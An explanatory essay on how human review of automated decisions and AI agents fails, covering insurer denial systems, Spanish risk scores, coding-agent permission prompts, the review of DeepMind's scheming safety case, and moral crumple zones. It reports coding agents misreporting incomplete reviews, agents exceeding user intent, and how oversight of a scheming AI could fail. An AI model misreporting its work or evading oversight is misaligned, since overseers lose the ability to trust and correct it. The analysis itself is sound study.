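The call workers in Allegheny County could look up a family's records before deciding whether to follow the risk score. An employer controls whether reviewers have time for such checks, what their screens show, how much work an override takes, and what happens to someone who disagrees with the system and turns out to be wrong. A bad choice on any of these can make approval the only practical option, even for skilled reviewers who resist automation bias.

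### When the caseload grows tenfold

Suppose five reviewers each spend six hours a day checking an AI tool's decisions, for a total of 1,800 minutes. They receive 180 cases a day, and the tool is wrong in 2% of them. A full check, which includes opening the file, takes eight minutes and catches 90% of errors. A glance takes 20 seconds and catches 10%.

The organisation then uses the tool for 1,800 cases a day and keeps the same five reviewers. If they glance at the cases they can't fully check, they have time for about 157 full checks a day.

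| Illustrative day | 180 cases | 1,800 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Time available per case | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Cases fully checked | 180 | about 157 |
| Errors by the tool | 3.6 | 36 |
| Errors missed | 0.36 | about 30 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 83% |

The caseload has grown tenfold, but about 83 times as many errors get through. Keeping the miss rate at 10% would take 40 reviewers. The five reviewers could catch more errors by choosing which cases to check, but only if the screen shows which decisions are doubtful.

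### The cost of disagreeing

Accepting an output may take one click, while an override often requires an explanation. If each explanation takes 15 minutes, correcting all 36 errors would take 540 minutes, or 30% of the team's day, not counting the time needed to find them.

Reviewers also consider how a mistake will affect them. A reviewer who accepts a wrong decision can blame the system, but one who overrides a correct decision can't. Suppose the penalty, such as a reprimand or lost bonus, is *a* for a wrong override and *b* for accepting a wrong output. A reviewer who cared only about these penalties would override when the chance that the system is wrong exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the penalties are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the penalty for a wrong override is four times as large, the threshold is 80%, and a reviewer who is 70% sure that the system is wrong would approve its decision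 anyway. Most reviewers also care about the people affected, so the formula overstates the effect of penalties. But an employer can still raise the miss rate by penalizing wrong overrides more heavily, even if reviewers remain just as good at spotting errors.

### Cigna's PxDx denials

Cigna, a large American health insurer, uses a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") for common and fairly cheap tests and treatments. Software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the procedure acceptable. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who can sign the denial.

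In 2023, ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum on internal documents about this process. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would take one working week at that average. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. If most claims took a fifth of a second each, as these did, the 1.2-second average would leave time for a one-minute review of only about one claim in 60.

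The savings depended on this speed. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That was roughly $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review would have cost. Spending even five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have occupied more than 70 doctors full-time for the two months. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

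Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 vitamin D test, which confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and overturned the decision. The reason for the test was in his file, but according to former employees, the doctors who signed PxDx denials did not see patients' files. A doctor who sees only the codes the software has already compared has no independent way to find the software's mistake.

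Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and never denies anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. It also said that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm" (quoted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). That fairly describes how simple the software is, but is irrelevant to whether the doctors check it. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna told a court that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they sign.

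Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the creation of the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. If he is right about the list, the lack of review may have harmed few patients, but it would still be wrong to count the doctors as a safeguard.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that because its doctors signed the denials, they had made the decisions, as its insurance plans promised. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California refused to accept that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that, on the patients' allegations, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.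 At that stage the court had to assume the allegations were true, so it made no finding about the figure. It also found that the algorithm, PxDx, had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs.

In August 2026 the parties agreed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to drop another plaintiff from the case, leaving two. Later that month, in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to request permission to represent everyone in the same position. The existing schedule sets a trial for 30 November 2027.

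### nH Predict and the 1% target

Medicare Advantage plans are private, taxpayer-funded alternatives to Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly serves older people. In 2020 UnitedHealth, the largest insurer in this market, bought naviHealth. NaviHealth's nH Predict algorithm estimates how long patients need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients.

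Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the nH Predict algorithm for the health news site STAT, in a series reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They describe Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020. Her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks, but the algorithm estimated a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a couple of days after the 15 days ended, although staff still had to move her with a lifting harness. She lost two appeals and went home after nearly three months with a bill of almost $40,000. A judge then ordered the insurer to pay in full.

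Anyone who saw Millam could tell that the estimate was wrong, but according to STAT's later reporting, naviHealth gave its employees a reason not to act on such knowledge. *Denied by AI*, STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, reports that the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who departed from the projections risked dismissal. A passage quoted in healthcareuncovered's *Reports and lawsuits allege UnitedHealth uses AI algorithms to cut off care* adds that employees were accountable for the patients they oversaw, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

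An invented caseload shows how tight such a target is. An employee has 20 patients with predicted stays of 15 days each, or 300 days in total. A 1% margin allows three extra days across all of them. A patient like Millam, who needs at least six weeks, uses at least 27 extra days. The employee must then cut at least 24 days in total from the other 19 patients' stays or miss the target.

Most employees who ignored the target would miss it by chance alone. If actual stays varied around an accurate prediction with a standard deviation of seven days, the total for 20 patients would fall within 1% of the prediction only about 8% of the time. Across thousands of patients, long and short stays would largely cancel out, so a company might reasonably track the figure to see whether nursing homes were keeping people too long, which some had done for decades. Applied to one employee's caseload, the target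 penalizes the exceptions that a human reviewer is there to make.

STAT (2023) reports internal messages from 2021 in which employees complained that their superiors had rejected their attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Several of these cases involved patients who still needed daily infusions for infections. One employee had raised such a case twice, but the company still denied it.

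UnitedHealth's subsidiaries have consistently replied that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. They call it a guide to the care a patient may need, and say decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This could be literally true and still misleading, because staff who can lose their jobs for disagreeing with the algorithm too often have a reason to follow it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) found that UnitedHealthcare's denials of nursing-home care accelerated after naviHealth began managing these cases. That fits the employees' account, though it doesn't show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

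The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023. In February 2025, a federal court in Minnesota dismissed several of their claims but let them argue that the company had broken its contracts (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of seven disputed categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In August, the parties were still arguing over whether the company could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The court had not yet decided whether the families could represent other patients, and the case had not gone to trial.

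### Spanish police and VioGén

Spain's police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be abused again. An officer completes a questionnaire with her, and the algorithm calculates a score, which determines how much protection she receives. Officers can raise the score if they think she is in greater danger.

Spanish police officers rarely change the risk scores produced by VioGén, an algorithm used to forecast gender violence. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure ten years later, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), The Star's reprint of the Times report. The woman in the headline is Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén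 scored as low risk in 2022. The police accepted the score and sent her home without further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later.

About 8% of the women VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated at low risk later reported further harm. A judicial review examined 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, and in 55 of them it had rated the risk negligible or low. This proportion doesn't measure VioGén's accuracy, because if most women receive low scores, many of the killings will come from that group even if each woman in it faces a much smaller risk than a woman with a high score.

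### What an override rate can show

The 95% figure doesn't prove that Spanish officers approve scores without thinking. If a system is right 97% of the time, an ideal reviewer overrides 3% of its outputs, and one who overrides 10% makes the results less accurate. A reviewer who overrides exactly 3% may still be overriding correct outputs and approving wrong ones. The table shows three reviewers who each see 10,000 outputs, of which 300 are wrong. Each output is a yes-or-no decision, so overriding a wrong one corrects it.

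| Invented reviewer | Override rate | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides exactly the wrong outputs | 3% | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 300 outputs at random | 3% | 9 | 291 | 582 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 300 |

An override rate becomes more informative once the system's error rate is known. Reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of outputs they override, so if the share of wrong outputs is *e* and the share they override is *o*, then:

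miss rate ≥ 1 − *o*/*e*

A 3% override rate is compatible with perfect review if the system is wrong 3% of the time, but if the system is wrong 20% of the time, the same rate means reviewers miss at least 85% of the errors.

RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, is less accurate. The Catalan government puts its success rate at 75% to 80%, according to Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*. Prison professionals make the final assessment, which seems to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Agreement in 80% of cases would be unremarkable, but if the professionals agreed with the algorithm in 95% of cases, they would be missing at least three-quarters of its errors.

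But some of those errors may be impossible to catch. A prediction counts as wrong if the prisoner later behaves differently, and even an excellent psychologist can't foresee everything a prisoner will do. Similarly, a low-risk rating from VioGén means that harm is unlikely, so some women who were rated correctly will still be harmed. Reviewers should be judged on the errors that a competent person could have recognised from the information available at the time.

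Comparing outcomes among cases with the same original score can help show whether officers recognise real danger. If the women whose scores officers raised go on to report more harm than those whose scores were left unchanged, the officers are probably recognising real danger. If they report less harm, the result would be ambiguous, because a higher score brings more protection, which may have prevented the harm.

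A better test of Cigna's PxDx denials would be to have independent doctors review the full files for a random sample. Appeals are a poor substitute because few patients file them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and the complaint in the UnitedHealth case puts the figure at 0.2%, according to The Hospitalist. Patients who appeal may have unusually strong cases, and their appeals don't show whether the denials that other patients accepted were correct.

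The most direct way to estimate the miss rate is to plant errors in the cases and count how many the reviewers miss. Records of time per case are easier to collect, and they can show that a review was too short to be careful. Someone who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim did not read the patient's file. But the records can't show that a longer review was careful, because someone who had a case open for ten minutes may have been answering email.

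### Failing to see an error and failing to act on it

The reported problems at Cigna and naviHealth would produce similar override rates for different reasons. PxDx doctors had neither the files nor the time to recognise a wrong denial. NaviHealth's employees recognised some wrong predictions, but they risked their jobs or met a refusal from above when they tried to correct them. The share of errors that a reviewer corrects is the product of two probabilities:

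share corrected = chance of recognising an error × chance of acting on it

Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of errors but act on only a quarter of those, so they correct 20% of all errors. Training that raises recognition to 95% raises the share corrected to only about 24%. If the company instead removes the penalty for disagreeing, and reviewers act on 90% of the errors they recognise, they correct 72%.

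To find out whether reviewers miss errors or notice them and approve them anyway, an organisation can plant errors and ask reviewers to record their judgement privately before they make the official decision. Reviewers who mark a planted error as wrong and then approve it need more authority or a different target, and more training will achieve little. Those who never mark it may lack time, information or skill, and permission to override won't help them. Managers must not see the private records, or reviewers will soon learn to give the same answer in both.

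## Approving the actions of AI agents

When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent reads files, edits some of them, runs commands and reacts to the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve every file edit and shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This made the user an approver, who decided many times an hour whether a single action could go ahead.

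### How a permission prompt works

When the agent proposes an action, such as deleting a folder, the software holds the command and shows it to the user. If the user allows it, the command runs. If the user refuses, the agent has to find another way or stop. An office agent can work the same way, for example by asking before it sends an email.

The user can also grant standing permission, so that the software stops asking about actions of that kind. Such a permission can be narrow, such as one for a tool that tidies code, but permission to run any Python program allows almost anything, including deleting files.

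Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a standing permission rule for shell commands, and that many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A safety case that counts the user as a barrier in every session would be wrong about those sessions, however carefully users read the prompts.

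### Many small steps

Someone approving an agent's actions sees one step out of perhaps hundreds, whereas a clinician checking a discharge letter sees the whole letter. The harm may come from how the steps combine. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Someone approving the message would have seen a reasonable question addressed to Alex. To spot the mistake, they would have had to check the recipient or remember that the agent had renamed its account.

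Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically entered about 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. An approver who closely checks only the final action will therefore often be too late. A language model did the classification. The sample contained only failures, so the study can't show how often agents fail.

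The approver may also depend on the agent's own account of its work. Wang and colleagues cite research in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap, so just over half of all runs ended in a misleading report. A user who reads only the agent's summary has nothing independent to check it against.

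### What users approve and what they miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the company put the figure at 97% and took it as a sign that many users approve by reflex. But most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate is weak evidence of reflexive approval, as it was with the Spanish police.

Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, but did not run it. It also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier allows or blocks actions in place of the user. The testers refused 143 of the commands and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command,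 which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier missed 11%. As a second barrier behind the classifier, the testers would have added very little. They caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so 110 would still have got through. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16.

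They also got worse with repetition. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Vigilance researchers find a similar decline in other monotonous tasks.

The 86% miss rate shouldn't be entered in a hazard log without adjustment. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer who knows which database holds customers' records has more reason to stop. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and benefits if users accept auto mode. But its users would have to miss less than an eighth as often as the testers did to reach the 10% miss rate that engineers allow for an alarm operator.

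### Confident programmers and silent defects

Besides answering permission prompts about what an agent may do, the user has to judge whether the finished work is right, which is closer to a reviewer's job. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who could program in Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, meaning it was wrong but passed the check. The instructions included a warning that the check covered only basic functions.

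One task was to calculate a customer's bill, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved, a miss rate of 61%. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had usually made some effort to check, as the breakdown of the 43 misses shows.

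| How far the participant got | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

A log that recorded whether the user had tested the code would therefore look reassuring in most of these cases. Confidence was no better a guide, averaging above 4 for resolved defects and only slightly less for missed ones. Time spent was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of that difference is the time it takes to fix a defect.

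After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They then resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. A visible failure may also have made them more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

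The overall miss rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% of those in another task. Real projects are also larger than these short tasks.

### The charge that agents degrade oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies build and deploy agents makes human oversight worse. Users have to supervise the agent while trying to finish their own work. To judge an approval prompt well, they must remember the plan, understand the current step and foresee its consequences, while the agent produces material faster than they can read it. The interface shows them what suits the agent's process rather than what a supervisor needs. Over months, people who delegate the work also lose the practice they need to judge it.

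They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success when training the next model. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward smooth summaries, which tired users will approve even more readily.

The evidence for these claims varies. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% supports the claim about fatigue within a session. Evidence on long-term skill loss is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with AI agents and success at resolving defects, but they studied only 36 people, too few to rule one out. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and have not measured it.

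One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for users to catch up. The improvement after feedback in the programming study suggests that people can adapt when they learn what they missed, but outside an experiment they often don't find out.

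Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but reject the objection that these would solve the problem. They point out that a tired user may not read them and that no interface can fix a session that has gone on too long. They want users to record their own view before seeing the agent's, approve related changes as a batch, take enforced breaks and regularly do the work without AI.

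### Fewer prompts and automated checks

Developers have mostly responded by asking users for approval less often. In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits those inside the project without asking. Most other actions go to a classifier, which can block them. A blocked agent looks for a safer route, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions from 14 August 2026.

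The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get a dangerous action approved. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse when it was given both the explanations and the results of earlier actions. Human approvers normally see the explanations.

In an earlier test, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. When it missed a case, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

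Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and limits on what an agent may do alone, so the two sides agree that people shouldn't approve hundreds of routine commands. But a user who returns to a prompt after 20 blocked actions has to understand a session they haven't followed, which is Bainbridge's problem of taking over. Escalation also doesn't protect against actions the classifier wrongly allows, because the user never gets a prompt for them.

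Approving a plan before the agent starts may be a better use of attention. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that users read plans, although 39% isn't the rate at which they catch errors, since many may just want a different approach. Reading plans is also more feasible than reading all the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading 15,000 lines would take 37.5 hours. But approving a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that it would.

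### Amazon's statement on human review

In June 2026, The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* was one of several articles that presented this view as Amazon's position. The articles trace back to a telephone interview with one executive, Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security, which Lyons (2026) published in The Register on 20 June as *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*.

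Brandwine said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. His claim is an experienced engineer's judgement, and Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence for the same point. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) also notes that Amazon has a commercial interest in removing human checkpoints, because they slow down the agents its customers pay to run.

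Brandwine's claim was narrower than the headline. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* explains that Amazon is moving away from high-speed human approval, not from all human supervision. Brandwine prefers to set automatic limits on what agents may do, give each agent a separate identity in the logs, and keep an employee responsible for its actions. In December, another Amazon engineer told Mint that people should be "on the loop", meaning that managers define in advance what agents can do. A manager who bars agents from deleting databases prevents every such deletion if the limit works, but can't catch a harmful action that the limits allow.

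### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Human oversight also supports arguments about much larger risks. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

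The requirement for such exceptional stealth depends on human oversight. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision of employees has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar supervision would need to be just as skilled. If supervision works less well on an AI than on people, a less stealthy model could be dangerous, and the test results would be less reassuring.

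*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the safety case that took about four person-months. The reviewers developed three counter-cases, structured arguments that a safety case may fail, and called one "unjustified reliance on human oversight". They object that the safety case doesn't specify what the oversight consists of in practice, and that the comparison with employees is weak.

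An AI can act faster than an employee, so a supervisor has less time to intervene. It can also produce more work than people can realistically review. Supervisors are subject to automation bias, fatigue and time pressure, and the model's outputs may manipulate them.

Errors by AI systems are also more likely to be correlated than human errors. Suppose each of 1,000 employees independently has a 1% chance of making a particular mistake on a given day. About ten will make it, which their supervisors can handle. If 1,000 copies of one model share the same flaw, there might be a 1% chance each day that all of them make the mistake. The average is still ten a day, but the supervisors would face none for months and then 1,000 at once.

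The reviewers also challenge the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Two software failures have caused such harm without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

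Whether these examples count as severe depends on the definition. Barrett and colleagues set their own threshold at $1 billion in losses or at least 100 deaths, because the safety case gave no definition. CrowdStrike's update meets that threshold, but the Knight Capital loss does not. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind has described severe harm as significant harm to humanity, and arguably neither event qualifies. Both events were accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can let a disastrous change through, but not how well those controls would detect deliberate sabotage. The safety case gave no data on how often Google DeepMind's staff catch a model's harmful actions, and the reviewers had none of their own.

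## The moral crumple zone: the argument and its critics

The front of a car crumples in a crash so that the driver doesn't take the full force. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the idea to people who supervise automated systems. When such a system fails, the nearest operator may take most of the blame despite having had little control over it. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Elish first posted a version of the paper in April 2016, two years before the Tempe crash described at the start of the current version.

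Elish's main cases share three features, though she doesn't present them as a checklist. The operator has limited control over the system, the operator has a formal duty to step in when it fails, and the public account of the failure centres on the operator's error. An operator with full control might deserve the blame, and few people would think of blaming an operator who had no duty to step in.

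Elish writes that an operator can come to bear the blame "accidentally or intentionally", and her discussion of autopilots shows how it can happen by accident. American certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to save the plane, the rules count only the pilot as having malfunctioned, even if whoever wrote them didn't want to blame pilots. Another American rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and it stayed the same for decades while autopilots took over most of the flying.

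### The operators at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had opened to release pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The emergency cooling system started automatically, but the operators overrode it, cutting its flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they thought the reactor's cooling system was filling up with water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which investigated that year, found that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the flow alone.

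The operators had poor information. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, and they took this to mean that the valve had closed. No instrument directly showed that the cooling water was turning to steam. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, some important indicators were on the back of the panel, and the printer that recorded the alarms ran more than an hour behind. But the Commission also found that the operators failed to heed other signs that the valve was open.

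The operators also had the formal duty. TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* names the four men on shift and notes that the federal regulator had licensed each one. Their employer and the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, had trained them, but the Commission judged the training greatly deficient for handling a serious accident. MIT Technology Review quotes one manufacturer's head of training, who told the Commission that his most important improvement had been to ban engineers from teaching operators.

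Other people had known about the danger and had more power to remove it. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency cooling. Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to give operators clear instructions, but the company issued none. A Three Mile Island operator complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the utility did nothing.

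The Commission that ran the official inquiry called the operators' actions the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident, but rejected "operator error" as the fundamental cause. It held the utility, its suppliers and the regulator responsible for the poor training, confusing procedures and badly designed control room. GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* and found that most investigators also blamed a combination of equipment, training, design and procedures.

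Elish is a little unfair to the Commission. She quotes its statement that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures" as an example of contrasting faulty people with sound equipment. But the Commission explained that it meant the whole system of people who build, run and regulate nuclear plants, and its next sentence criticised the plant's management and the regulator. Still, the wording was easy to misunderstand. At a hearing printed in U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980), Senator Gary Hart mentioned serious problems with the control room's design, then summed up the findings as "the equipment is fine; it is just the people running it that are flawed".

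The press coverage supports Elish's argument better. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it "primarily on human error". An Associated Press story in May had a similar headline and didn't mention the poor design of control rooms until the end. But it began by explaining that the operators couldn't tell what was happening in the reactor, which partly excuses them. Elish also selected these articles and didn't count how many others differed.

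Twenty years later, a journalist said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators hadn't intervened. The Commission had reached the same conclusion about the cooling system. So an account whose claims about causes are all true can still turn operators into a moral crumple zone if it leaves out the people who made the operators' mistake likely.

### The pilots of Air France 447

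Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot can't work without that measurement, so it switched off and left two fairly junior pilots to fly the plane. One pulled the nose up, and the wings stalled, meaning that they no longer produced enough lift.

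Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down. In normal operation, the Airbus's computers override any command that would cause a stall, but this protection disappeared when the speed readings failed. According to Elish, the two pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, mainly monitoring the computers. They therefore had little chance to practise recovering from a stall by hand, which is the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

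The plane also made the problem harder to understand. At one point, one pilot was pushing his control stick forward while the other pulled his back, and neither could feel the other's movements. When the wings reached an extreme angle, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it made the reading valid again and restarted the warning. The plane hit the water less than five minutes after the sensors froze.

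French accident investigators found that the frozen sensors had started the chain of events, but that the crew's responses ultimately led to the crash. According to Elish, they also listed the feedback from the plane's systems, poor communication and insufficient training as factors. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. A typical CNN story said they had lost "cognitive control" and mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up. According to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), an AP investigation found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of sensor since at least 2002.

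This case fits the concept less well than Three Mile Island, because Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to react and that recovery was possible for some time. Their control was limited mainly by how Air France had prepared them and how Airbus had designed the cockpit. Calling this "limited control" is reasonable, but it makes the concept much broader, since almost any professional's mistake has some connection to training or design.

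A French court has since gone further than Elish. Air France and Airbus had consistently blamed pilot error, and a lower court acquitted them of manslaughter in 2023. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies, held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, as AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports. The court didn't rule out errors by the pilots, but the presiding judge said "nothing can be held against them", because nobody had sufficiently prepared them for such a complex failure. Both companies said they would appeal.

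The ruling supports Elish's view that the early accounts put too much blame on the pilots. It also shows that a moral crumple zone can be temporary, although the correction took 17 years and the pilots had died by then.

### Responsibility gaps, meaningful human control and scapegoats

In 2004, before Elish wrote, the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a related worry. He argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", because neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control what they will do, so it would be unjust to hold either responsible. Elish's cases are different. At Three Mile Island, several people were rightly responsible, and the problem was that the public heard mostly about the operators.

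A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can also occur together, if people fill a real gap by blaming whoever was nearest. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 chapter, denies that autonomous AI creates such a gap. If that is right, Elish's concern matters more, because someone will always deserve the blame and may escape it.

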